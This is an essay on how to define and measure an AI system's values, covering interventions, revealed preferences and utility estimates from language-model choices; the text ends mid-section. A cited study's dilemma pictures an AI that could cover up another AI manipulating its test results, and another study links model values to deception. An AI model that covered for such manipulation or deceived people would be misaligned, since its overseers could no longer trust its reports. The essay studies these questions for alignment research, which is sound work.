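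This answer has a limit, since a sufficiently flexible search can find almost any pattern. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any algorithm can be mapped onto any network that solves the same task. One assumption is that no layer loses information about the input. They also tested language models on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right continuation is "Juana". With a flexible enough mapping, 100 percent of interventions had the effect that the chosen algorithm predicts, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

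Sutter and colleagues measured this on held-out sentences, so holding some examples back was not enough to reveal the problem. Accuracy was low when the held-out sentences contained only names the mapping had not seen in training. Under the interventionist definition, then, an experimenter who claims to have found a distributed value should test it on new kinds of situations as well as new examples of the old kinds.

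With that precaution, the reply handles the blueberry example fairly well. tsvibt grants that someone with different but equally versatile hands would learn to refer to blueberries about as well. That suggests the value depends on the hands as the planner's target color depends on its map. The planner couldn't fetch anything without a map, but an experimenter can still change the target color without changing the map.

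The friendship is a more serious problem because its parts are memories, skills and habits of attention, which the specificity checks require an experimenter to leave intact. It may be impossible to remove the friendship without damaging them. tsvibt concedes that the situation is partly temporary, since a person could write down that someone is a good friend and later rely on the note. Until then, a person might have a friendship that has no locus with high specificity. That person clearly still values their friend, so it is better to conclude that the definition covers one kind of value, which people may have fewer of than a deliberately designed mind would.

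Aronowitz's main argument is that a person's values may also lie in how she divides up her options. Masha, for example, grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer believes it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?" If she had asked whether to have something spicy, she might have eaten a different meal. Aronowitz argues that Masha's old values survive in this division, and that the division is part of what she values. An experimenter who edited only the part of her brain that registers reward would miss it.

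But Masha's way of dividing up her options could itself be a locus. If an intervention replaced "meat or dairy?" with "spicy or not?" and her meals changed predictably over many weeks, it would have considerable reach. Masha would then have values in two places, which the definition allows. Aronowitz also limits the argument to agents like humans, whose ways of dividing up options have sources beyond their current goals, such as upbringing and language. The argument doesn't apply to a maze-walking robot whose designers chose its way of representing the maze to suit its reward.

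### Which cheese, when and how much?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, question whether anyone can measure goals objectively. They describe a problem of granularity. One can add a further condition to any description of a goal, and it is hard to show which version the agent is pursuing. In their example, a mouse appears to have the goal of eating some cheese. Does it want that particular piece, or would any cheese do? Would it still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later? If someone separated the cheese from its proteins, which portion would the mouse choose? Would legal rights to the cheese satisfy it? Similarly, a tennis player might want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin.

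They direct the argument partly at measures such as one by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores how well we can predict an agent's decisions by assuming it optimizes a given utility function. They conclude that such a score describes how well someone's model fits a system and does not reveal an objective property of that system.

Reach has the same problem, because the experimenter chooses both the class of situations and the description of the behavior. Suppose the experimenter predicts that the edited planner will fetch the blue ball "within a minute". If every room is small, this prediction succeeds in the same 76 rooms as "fetches the blue ball", so the two descriptions have the same reach.

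The score depends on which situations and which prediction the experimenters choose, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. Eronen points out that although people choose which variables to study, whether one variable depends on another is a fact about the world. How much of a substance dissolves depends on the solvent, so chemists name the solvent when they report solubility. Experimenters can likewise state the class of situations and the prediction when they report reach, and others can check the result. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to something like this. They don't consider existing measures fundamentally misguided, but they want researchers to make their assumptions prominent and use the measures only in suitable settings.

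*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a similar answer in defense of measures of goal-directedness, but notes that they show only that maximizing some objective approximates the agent's behavior well, not that the objective is the agent's own. More testing can rule out some candidate objectives. If the planner took two minutes to fetch the blue ball in a larger room, for instance, that would count against the objective of fetching it within a minute. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent maximizes utility optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and the observer has full observability and can design the environments. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

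Interventions inside the agent provide evidence that choices alone do not. The planner's target color can be "red" or "blue", but suppose it has no setting for a shade or a time limit. An experimenter can then say that the planner does not distinguish crimson from scarlet, because no setting of the variable would make it prefer one to the other. The available settings limit how finely we should describe the value, but they don't determine the description completely. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. If cheese is the only yellow thing in every maze, an edit that stops the search supports "searching for cheese" and "searching for something yellow" equally. Putting a yellow block in the maze could help distinguish the two.

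Rajcic and Søgaard also report an experiment that may seem to count against finding goals inside networks at all. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers did better than chance. They take this as evidence that goals are not directly encoded, since networks can implement the same goal in many ways.

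The experiment shows how hard it is to read a goal from the weights of a network one has never studied. Two networks can do the same computation but have different raw weights because their neurons are in a different order. An interventionist, however, only needs to find a place to intervene in the network under study, and can use a different place in the next network. Nobody in this experiment changed a network's weights or activations to see what it would do.

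So an agent's values are relative to a range of situations, but this is a limited problem for the definition. "This agent values cheese" is shorthand for a claim about some range of situations, and no range is correct for every purpose. A developer has a reason to choose the situations in which people will use the system.

### Ends and means

The variable that makes the planner collect keys to locked alcoves meets both conditions, although keys are only a means to red balls. An experimenter can test for this by changing the planner's beliefs, for example by editing its map to show every alcove as unlocked. If the planner then stops collecting keys, they were a means, but if it continues, it may want them for their own sake.

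A commenter under *Value systematization* describes someone who is about to send money to a friend through account A, then realizes that the friend's account is actually B and sends it there instead. The new belief redirects the payment without changing the wish to help the friend. Kenton and colleagues' test with the mouse uses similar logic, but they change how the world works and wait for the mouse to learn, whereas here the experimenter edits the belief directly.

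The experimenter has to leave the key-collecting variable alone during this test. Holding it at "on" would cut it off from the planner's beliefs, so the planner would collect keys whatever it believed, and keys would look like an end even if they were only a means. The experimenter also has to know what the keys might be for. If the planner uses keys both to open alcoves and to switch on lights, telling it that the alcoves are unlocked won't stop it from collecting keys, and it will seem to value them for themselves.

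The test can detect a change in values that might not show in ordinary behavior for years. In an example from *Value systematization*, someone who values honesty for its own sake later becomes a utilitarian and concludes that honesty matters only as a means to maximizing welfare. They might remain honest in most situations. But if an experimenter convinced them that a particular lie would do good and no harm, they would now tell it, whereas before the change they would have refused.

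The same post expresses doubt that motivations can be divided cleanly into ends and means. Utilitarians usually pursue a few instrumental goals by default instead of working out the consequences of each action from first principles. Such a goal might survive a change of belief until the person reconsidered it, and some people might never reconsider. One discussant suggests that humans forget which of their goals were instrumental. I think a goal that persists after someone stops believing it serves any purpose has in practice become an end. Other goals take varying amounts of time to disappear, so the test separates ends from means only by degree.

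Some changes are hard to classify as changes of belief or of value. Aronowitz describes Hamza, who always picks the option best for birds. When he buys windows, he thinks of his choice as between single and double panes, and he picks double because single panes are slightly worse for birds. A visible coating would protect birds much better. Hamza knows this but doesn't frame his choice around it. If someone got him to think in terms of coatings, he would choose differently without learning any new fact about windows. On the usual view, he cares fully about birds but thinks about the problem badly. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent if he consistently failed to consider what matters to birds.

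Changing a system's beliefs about means separates ends from means in clear cases, and the definition needs a test like this if "values" is to cover only ends. A developer may want to know about both, because a broad subgoal can affect a system's behavior as much as an end can, as long as the system keeps the belief behind it.

### Control without valuing

A person whose brain could not be altered without killing them might still love their children. If having values required being open to modification, this person would have none, and the definition would be about controllability.

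One can reply by reading interventions counterfactually, so that it doesn't matter whether anyone could make the change. Geiger and colleagues attribute this reading to Woodward and contrast it with the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which they take to be about manipulation that people can carry out in practice. Eronen adds that it must still be reasonably clear what the intervention would involve and how it would change the variable. The fatal attempts don't meet Woodward and Hitchcock's conditions for an intervention, because they affect the person's behavior by a route that bypasses love. The relevant test is how the person would act if they were alive and well but the relevant part were different.

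I think this reply succeeds, but it means that an agent can have values that give its developer none of the "scalable control" that interested the commenter who proposed the definition.

Showing the reverse case, control without valuing, requires changing the reconstruction. Suppose the planner has an override slot that is always empty in normal use. If someone writes "blue" in it, the planner ignores its target color and fetches blue balls. This edit works in the same 76 of 80 rooms as changing the target color, and the planner still leaves at the bell and lights the right lamp, so the slot has the same reach and specificity as target color. But the slot doesn't help explain why the unedited planner fetches red balls, so it is odd to count it among the planner's values.

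A third condition would exclude the slot: the current setting of a locus must help to produce the agent's current behavior. An experimenter can check this by disabling parts of the unedited agent. Disabling the empty slot changes nothing, whereas disabling target color stops the planner from fetching red balls. (If the planner kept a backup copy of its target color, the experimenter would have to disable both.)

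Sutter and colleagues report similar concerns about real networks, where methods for finding a network's variables may add new information to the network instead of showing how it already works. Geiger and colleagues accept that a mapping can in principle give an experimenter complete control over a system but explain little about it. They consider it a better sign if the mapping uses parts that are "native to how the system works", because such a mapping is more likely to predict what the system will do with new inputs.

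Emotions in language models are a more specific example. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear but attribute it to a fictional character or to the user. Steering the model toward fear may then change what it writes because the model uses the concept of fear, like many other concepts, to predict text. According to the paper, evidence that the emotion belongs to the system would have to include structure that tracks the system's own history and circumstances, beyond what human ideas about emotion can explain.

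The same caution applies to values. If steering a model toward greed makes the characters in its stories greedier, the edit might have a high reach across stories. The edit would be better evidence about the model's own values if it also changed how the model spent money on a user's behalf. Even then, the model might be playing a greedy character, so the third condition matters here too.

### Values that change with learning

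The wish for a parliament to settle even unforeseen issues is what tsvibt calls a process value, a value about how a mind should make decisions or modify itself. It may be easier to locate than a friendship. *Ah Motiva 2* compares it to a table that supports many things but remains separate from them.

Valuing a procedure is compatible with the definition. Suppose a group of software agents has a setting that determines whether they decide by majority vote or let one member decide. An experimenter who changes it to "vote" can't predict what the group will decide about a new kind of problem, but can predict that it will vote. The setting could therefore have high reach over problems the experimenter never considered.

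It is less clear that the value would last. tsvibt imagines a parliament that can't understand a new technology powerful enough to shift control elsewhere. The parliament may still handle everything people bring to it, but whoever can use the technology will have no reason to give the parliament any control. In a single mind, the technology might correspond to a new way of thinking. tsvibt concludes that a process value has to extend to whatever the mind learns, or other values will displace it.

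Learning can also change what a value is about. *Value systematization* describes how an agent may come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A commenter on the post doubts that learning more about the world has to change an agent's values in this way. Suppose someone wants a particular gear to turn once a minute and already knows how that gear moves. It is unclear why learning what the gear does in the larger machine would change what they want.

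The post's author replies that the gear might repair itself by constantly replacing its atoms, leaving no clear line between it and another gear. "The gear that moves the piston" might be much simpler to define, and the person might come to value that instead. They would then be happy for someone to swap the original gear for a copy. The commenter thinks this person has discovered what they valued all along. Either way, an experimenter who had predicted the person's behavior in terms of the original gear would start making mistakes after the swap.

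We can answer part of this objection by saying that an agent has its values at a particular time. An edit might have a reach of 0.95 today and 0.4 after a year of learning without either measurement being wrong. The experimenter can also let the edited agent learn before testing it, so that the score reflects how well the change lasts. Geiger and colleagues note that predicting a system's behavior after further learning generally requires some understanding of how it learns, which a mapping of its present variables doesn't provide.

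This makes the definition consistent with changing values, but tsvibt wants a way to specify a mind's ultimate effects, and the definition doesn't provide one. Experimenters can only test the kinds of learning they can arrange. Suppose the edited planner learns the layout of 80 new rooms and still fetches the blue ball in nearly all of them. That is good evidence that the edit will survive learning about more rooms, but much weaker evidence about what the planner would do after learning that a ball's apparent color depends on the light.

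## What observed choices can show

Many people who need to know what an AI system values can't look inside it. A hospital that pays for access to a language model can show it cases and record its decisions, but can't read or edit its activations. If values are simply patterns in choice, the hospital has all the access it needs to learn the model's values.

### From consistent choices to a utility function

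Samuelson stated his condition for a shopper who buys baskets of goods. Let p·x be the cost of basket x at prices p. If the shopper buys x when y costs no more (p·x ≥ p·y), then x must cost more than y at any prices p′ at which the shopper buys y (p′·x > p′·y). Suppose apples and pears cost $1 each, and someone buys four apples and two pears for $6 when two apples and three pears would have cost $5. Pears then go up to $3, and they buy two apples and three pears for $11. These choices violate the condition, because the first basket would have cost only $10 at the new prices.

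An agent that only ever chooses between two options can meet this condition and still have cyclic preferences. It might take a red ball over a blue one, a blue over a green, and a green over a red, without ever reversing its choice on a pair. If it is then offered all three balls at once, whichever ball it takes, it leaves behind one that it preferred when it had only those two to choose from, which breaks the condition. An agent that meets the condition in every choice among two or three options from a finite set therefore ranks those options without cycles, and a utility function represents that ranking.

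In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when choices fix the distances between options as well as their order. Their theorem is about gambles with known probabilities. An agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. Two of them are the familiar ones, completeness (the ranking covers every pair) and transitivity, which must now hold for gambles too. The other two are:

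- Continuity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that offers A or C to one that offers B or C at the same odds.

Suppose an agent prefers red balls to blue balls and blue balls to grey boxes. An observer can give red a utility of 1 and grey a utility of 0, since the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. The observer then looks for a gamble between red and grey that the agent finds as good as a blue ball. If that gamble offers red with probability 0.6, the utility of blue is 0.6. The observer can then predict that the agent will prefer an even chance of blue or grey, which has an expected utility of 0.3, to a one-in-four chance of red (otherwise grey), which has an expected utility of 0.25.

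The theorem does not require the agent to contain this function, since a long enough table of choices between gambles could meet all four conditions.

That neutrality about mechanism is also a strength. An observer can apply the same test to a person, a company and a neural network, and others can repeat it. One clear reversal is also enough to refute the claim that an agent has consistent preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, acknowledge that their methods describe only a model's observable behavior, which is why they could study commercial models. If a model wrongly sends a patient home, the harm to the patient is the same whichever computation caused the error. Interventionists rely on choices too, because they measure reach by watching what the edited agent does.

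### Splitting behavior into aims and errors

Agents make mistakes. A chess player who overlooks a checkmate chooses a losing move without wanting to lose. To infer what such an agent wants, an observer has to separate its aims from its errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer can't do this from behavior alone.

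Armstrong and Mindermann describe behavior by a policy π, which gives the agent's action in every state. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer has to find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the entire policy, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing.

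Any reward function can pass this test. For any R, we can define a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives, and then p(R) = π. All of the following explanations fit every move the red-ball agent makes:

- It wants red balls and plans well. R gives 1 for each red ball, and p gets as much reward as possible.
- It hates red balls and plans as badly as it can. The reward is −R, and the planner gets as little of it as possible.
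- It wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner makes these moves regardless.
- It wants to make exactly the moves it makes. The reward is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for any other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

An assistant trying to help this agent could do a lot of harm if it picked the wrong explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function fits the agent's behavior and makes the assistant's losses at least half the maximum possible.

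Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Given any planner and reward that fit, a few more lines of code apply the planner to the reward and produce π, so no explanation can be much simpler than π itself. But a few lines added to a program for π also generate the explanation that the agent wants nothing, or that it wants exactly these moves, so both are close to the simplest possible. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes only a few lines, so hating red balls and planning badly is about as simple an explanation as wanting them and planning well.

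The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the code "0". The result therefore applies to languages in which the basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Counting running time as well as length doesn't change the result.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behavior is more complex than the silly ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and errors would have to specify the size of every such bias. For an agent as simple as the planner with its target color, the sensible explanation might be about as short as the silly ones.

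People can judge what others want, and they largely agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observing behavior, about which aims are reasonable and which mistakes are typical. Revealed preference explicitly makes one such assumption, that the agent is rational.

### When an intervention would settle the matter

An experimenter who can edit the planner has more evidence than its policy alone. After the experimenter changes its target color to blue, the planner fetches blue balls in rooms of every layout. If target color encodes the planner's reward, this result counts against the hypothesis that the planner wants nothing, because an agent that ignored its reward would not respond to a change in it. The claim that the edit replaced one fixed set of moves with another would not explain why one small variable changes the moves in all the rooms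 together while the map stays the same.

The explanation that the planner wants exactly its own moves also has a problem, because it treats the entire policy as the reward. On this view, an edit to the map would change the planner's values as much as an edit to the target color. But only the map edit makes the planner light the wrong lamp.

Editing the agent cannot show whether it wants red balls and plans well or hates them and plans badly. For every setting of target color, we can describe the planner as maximizing a reward function that favors that color or as minimizing one that penalizes it, and both descriptions predict the same behavior. A developer can predict what an edit will do without resolving this ambiguity, but anyone who wants to give the agent what it wants has to assume that the agent is at least somewhat good at getting it.

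In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his manner, that his hand is better. If we could read her algorithm, we would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether she calls when those chances are above or below one half. We could test this with an intervention that makes Bob look timid, since the flatterer would then fold, while the Alice who considers only the cards would still call.

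Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if we are confident that the variables in the algorithm mean what they appear to mean. They also note that if Alice were human, it would help to see her choices in other situations, such as a hand in which she knows Bob's cards.

Editing settles less when the agent has no separate parts, or when the dispute is about what to call a part. The table agent contains only stored actions. In the social security number example, an intervention might locate the brain process that lets an irrelevant number affect a price, and might even switch it off, but we still wouldn't know whether that process distorted the person's values or was part of them.

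### Estimating a language model's utilities

Researchers who estimate utilities from choices usually get around the problem by assuming a planner. They suppose that the agent tends to take the option with the higher utility, with some random variation. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, use a version of this random-utility model in which the utility of each outcome *x* varies around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

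P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *z*. As an invented example, let a horse have a mean utility of 1.0, a kayak 0.2 and a $10 note −0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1. The formula predicts that the model will pick the horse over the kayak in Φ(0.8) = 79 percent of trials and the kayak over the $10 in Φ(0.7) = 76 percent. It also predicts that the horse will beat the $10 in Φ(1.5) = 93 percent. If the actual figure were 60 percent, these utilities would be wrong.

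Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and usually ten times. Estimating two numbers for each outcome gives 1,000 numbers for 124,750 possible pairs, so they are not guaranteed to fit the pairs held back from the estimation well.

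The fit on held-out pairs improved as models got larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, became rarer and made up less than 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest models, which date from 2024. The utility that larger models gave to a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions require. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 percent of the time.

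Linear probes could also predict these utilities from the activations of larger models. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that the models represent utilities internally. Since they only read the activations, the barometer problem applies, and the result doesn't show that the models choose by consulting those representations. (Later researchers have fitted a steering direction to utilities of this kind, which is a more direct test.)

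Some of the fitted values are alarming. GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. But no lives depended on these answers, and Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly eliciting stated preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities by training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reproduce the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played six citizens per question, with profiles drawn from US census data. The training objective also included a term to keep Llama's activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Llama's agreement with the assembly's majority on held-out questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. If we treat the retraining as an intervention, its reach on these questions was 0.17, out of a possible 0.27.

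The held-out questions were not very new, though. The 12,746 questions covered 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 68 of them, and almost every outcome in the test must also have appeared in training. On the open questions, the model named its highest-utility option 36.6 percent of the time before training and 30.0 percent afterwards, when measured against its new utilities. This suggests that its free answers shifted somewhat with its forced choices, but it doesn't show which part of the network was responsible.

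### Preferences among better and worse versions

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubted that a good fit to a fixed list of outcomes shows coherent values. They reasoned that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They turned outcomes from *Utility Engineering* into "ladders" of seven versions each, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before.

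A language model wrote the versions, people revised some of them, and another language model checked that the order of each ladder was clear. Ajavi and colleagues kept 100 ladders. They had 16 model configurations (some models appear twice, with step-by-step reasoning on and off) choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. This produced 3,000 curves per configuration, each showing how often the model chose each of a ladder's seven versions over one alternative. A coherent model's curve should never fall as the versions improve.

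When models compared two versions of an outcome from the same ladder, which ranks versions from worse to better, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average. The study also tracked how likely a model was to choose an outcome over a different alternative as the outcome improved. Only 59.5 percent of these curves never fell, and the figure ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 percent across configurations. In an example from *Incoherent Values?*, MINT's presentation of the study, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between human happiness and saving one alligator. It became less likely to choose happiness at two points where the happiness increased, including the last step to the happiest version.

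Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3 percent, the middle one 54.1 and the largest 41.3. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 percent, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score from 79.5 to 70.7.

The test is very strict, since a single small dip anywhere along a curve counts as a failure. The lowest-scoring configuration, a GLM-4.5 model with no assistant training, had curves that were on average very close to ones that never fall (an R² of 0.964), so many of its failures must have been slight. But a flat curve passes, so a model that always saves the alligator, whatever the person feels, looks perfectly coherent. Ajavi and colleagues report that Opus 4.6, which scored highest, had notably flat curves.

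They also checked whether a version's place on its ladder helped predict choices they had held back. Their score was the chance that the prediction gave a higher probability to a trial in which the model chose the ladder option than to one in which it didn't. The average was 91.8 percent, compared with 66.4 percent when they shuffled the places. The models' choices therefore follow the order of the ladders overall, but not in every detail. This is compatible with the rarity of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, where three randomly chosen outcomes will often be far apart in value. Small inconsistencies show up first between options that are close in value, such as neighbors on a ladder.

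### Decisions under uncertainty

When an agent acts under uncertainty, an observer can't infer its preferences without knowing its beliefs. Suppose a model must label a patient as ill or healthy, and it chooses ill. If it assigned illness a probability of 0.2, it must treat a missed illness as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it assigned a probability of 0.5, it might treat the two errors as equally bad.

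Yamin and colleagues therefore asked four model configurations for a probability and, separately, for a decision. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants, and the model could diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. The researchers then estimated three costs: for a false alarm, for a missed illness and for deferring. They assumed that the model chooses action *a* with probability

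P(*a*) = exp(−*L*(*a*)) / Σ exp(−*L*(*a*′)),

where *L*(*a*) is the expected cost of the action given the model's stated probability, and the sum runs over all three actions. With a probability of illness of 0.2 and costs of 1, 5 and 0.6, diagnosing illness has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, ruling it out 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and deferring 0.6. The formula then gives probabilities of 33, 27 and 40 percent.

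The best action under the estimated costs matched the model's actual decision in 61 to 82 percent of cases. When Yamin and colleagues asked the models what costs they used, the best action under those reported costs matched only 24 to 60 percent of decisions. The comparison somewhat favors the estimated costs, because the researchers had fitted them to the same decisions. For Llama-4 Scout, the two were nearly equal, at 61.3 percent for the estimated costs and 60.4 percent for the costs it reported case by case. In some settings, some models also deferred so often that their decisions were easy to match.

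A harder test is whether the estimates predict what happens when something changes. The researchers told the models to use particular costs, and calculated in advance how much this should improve their decisions by the standard of those costs. Predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. When the researchers replaced the costs they had requested with the costs that the models' new decisions implied, the correlation rose to 0.91, which suggests that much of the error came from models not fully adopting the costs. (The second figure is less of a prediction, because it uses the new decisions.)

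The researchers then gave the models the correct probability of illness, which should have changed only the models' beliefs. The predictions failed, with a correlation of −0.26. The models had started to act as if deferring carried a higher penalty, and once the researchers allowed for the new penalties, the correlation was 0.75. Under the interventionist definition, the prompt lacked specificity because it was intended to change the models' beliefs but also changed their apparent preferences.

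### Stated values, forced choices and neutral answers

The models' poor reports of their own costs are one case of a wider gap between what models say and how they act. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared how language models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, when asked directly and when they have to act. For the second ranking, they used 3,000 written dilemmas. In one, an AI system finds that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing it would halt clinical trials that are helping terminal patients. The researchers counted each choice as a win for the values behind it and ranked the values with a rating method from chess.

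The correlation between stated and revealed rankings, where 1 means identical and −1 means opposite, was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly, but first in their choices. The revealed rankings were more stable than the stated ones. Claude's revealed rankings had an agreement score of 0.762 across different kinds of dilemma, where 1 is perfect, while its stated rankings scored 0.550 across different wordings of the direct question.

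"Revealed" is a strong word here, since the models were still answering questions about imaginary situations. The format of such questions can also affect the answers. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) cites Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), among others, for the point that answers to forced binary choices are highly sensitive to framing and task constraints.

Mahajan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 24 models and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". On the direct questions, models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time, and the researchers left those answers out of the rankings. When neutral answers were allowed only on the direct questions, the correlation between stated and revealed values for Llama-3.1-405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they were allowed in the dilemmas too, the correlation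 for many models fell to around zero or below, because the models made so few definite choices. The size of the gap between stated and revealed values therefore depends heavily on which answers the researcher permits.

A neutral answer could mean that the model is indifferent, or that it has no ranking of the two options, in which case its preferences are incomplete and no utility function represents them. Mazeika and colleagues favor indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" whether the car or the $3,000 came first, but consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. A smaller change in the amount would be more informative. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at $3,000, another $50 should make it choose the money. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $4,000, it would seem to have no precise exchange rate between the car and money.

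Chiu and colleagues hoped that revealed values would give early warning of dangerous behavior. For each value and type of risky behavior, they calculated a relative risk: the probability of the behavior when the value supports the chosen action divided by the probability when it doesn't. If models deceived someone in 30 percent of the choices a value supported and 20 percent of the others, the relative risk would be 1.5. A language model assigned the values and risks to each action, so some of these associations may reflect how that model interpreted the dilemmas.

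Chiu and colleagues also report that the values predict risky behavior in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. This is better evidence because it concerns behavior outside the dilemmas. But a value could predict harmful answers without contributing to them. For example, safety training might raise the rank of privacy and, separately, teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

### Measuring how far a goal explains behavior

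In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how strongly an agent's behavior points to a given goal, rather than which goal fits best. Their measure compares two predictions of the agent's behavior. In the first, the agent pursues a particular utility function with some level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. In the second, it chooses completely at random. The score is the average difference between the log probabilities that the two predictions assign to the agent's actual choices, at the skill level that fits best.

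Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese gives "toward" a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting random choice gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, and an agent that can't affect the outcome scores zero. Multiplying every utility by the same number doesn't change the score.

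That number may be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the agent's results are an accident. They note that one could add a minus sign to the score of any agent that does worse than chance. Armstrong and Mindermann would call that sign an assumption about the planner. Rajcic and Søgaard dispute the objectivity of this measure, among others.

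The planner and the table agent each choose among three alcoves and always take the red ball, so both score ln 3, or about 1.10, for the goal of fetching red balls. Someone who only wants to predict what the two agents do in those 100 rooms can treat them alike without losing accuracy.

If the hospital wants to know how often a model will miss heart disease in patients like its own, it can test the model on past cases, and a consistent set of costs would help predict the model's decisions on new ones. But if the model defers too often, the developer can't tell from the ratio of costs what to change inside it, or which other decisions would change as a result.

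## Editing the goals of a maze-solving network

Researchers can edit a small network that anyone can download, whereas they can only observe a commercial model. In early 2023, a team supervised by Alex Turner edited a network that guides a mouse through mazes toward cheese. The team drew its ideas about what to look for from shard theory.

### Values as responses to context

Quintin Pope and Turner explain shard theory with the example of a baby who comes to value juice, which *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells. When the baby enjoys drinking juice, reward strengthens whatever led to the juice, such as grabbing at the pouch, moving around to find it and, eventually, working out where it might be. *Shard Theory*, an Alignment Forum reference entry, applies the same account to artificial networks. A 2023 interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP covers whether superhuman AI will look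 like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

This definition covers many things that people don't usually call values. One proponent tested positive for COVID and realized that this meant isolating alone. That bad experience might have weakened the proponent's tendency to take tests, and the shard account would call the result a narrow value against taking COVID tests. The proponent admits that such a broad definition has a real drawback, and prefers to call this example a "subshard", while a reader suggested "aversion". The interventionist definition would also count the aversion as a value, but only in situations where someone might take a test, because removing it would change little else.

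Turner listed shard theory's predictions in a discussion under *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the post that first reported the team's results. The theory predicts that an agent will have several goals activated by different contexts, and that the situations in which it earned reward will help predict those contexts. It also predicts that each goal will consist of smaller parts that an experimenter can influence separately. By contrast, an agent with a single utility function for getting cheese quickly would count the steps to the cheese and ignore how close it looks. Before the project began, Turner proposed a behavioral test of whether the straight-line distance to the cheese affects the mouse's choice after accounting for the number of steps.

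### What the mouse goes after

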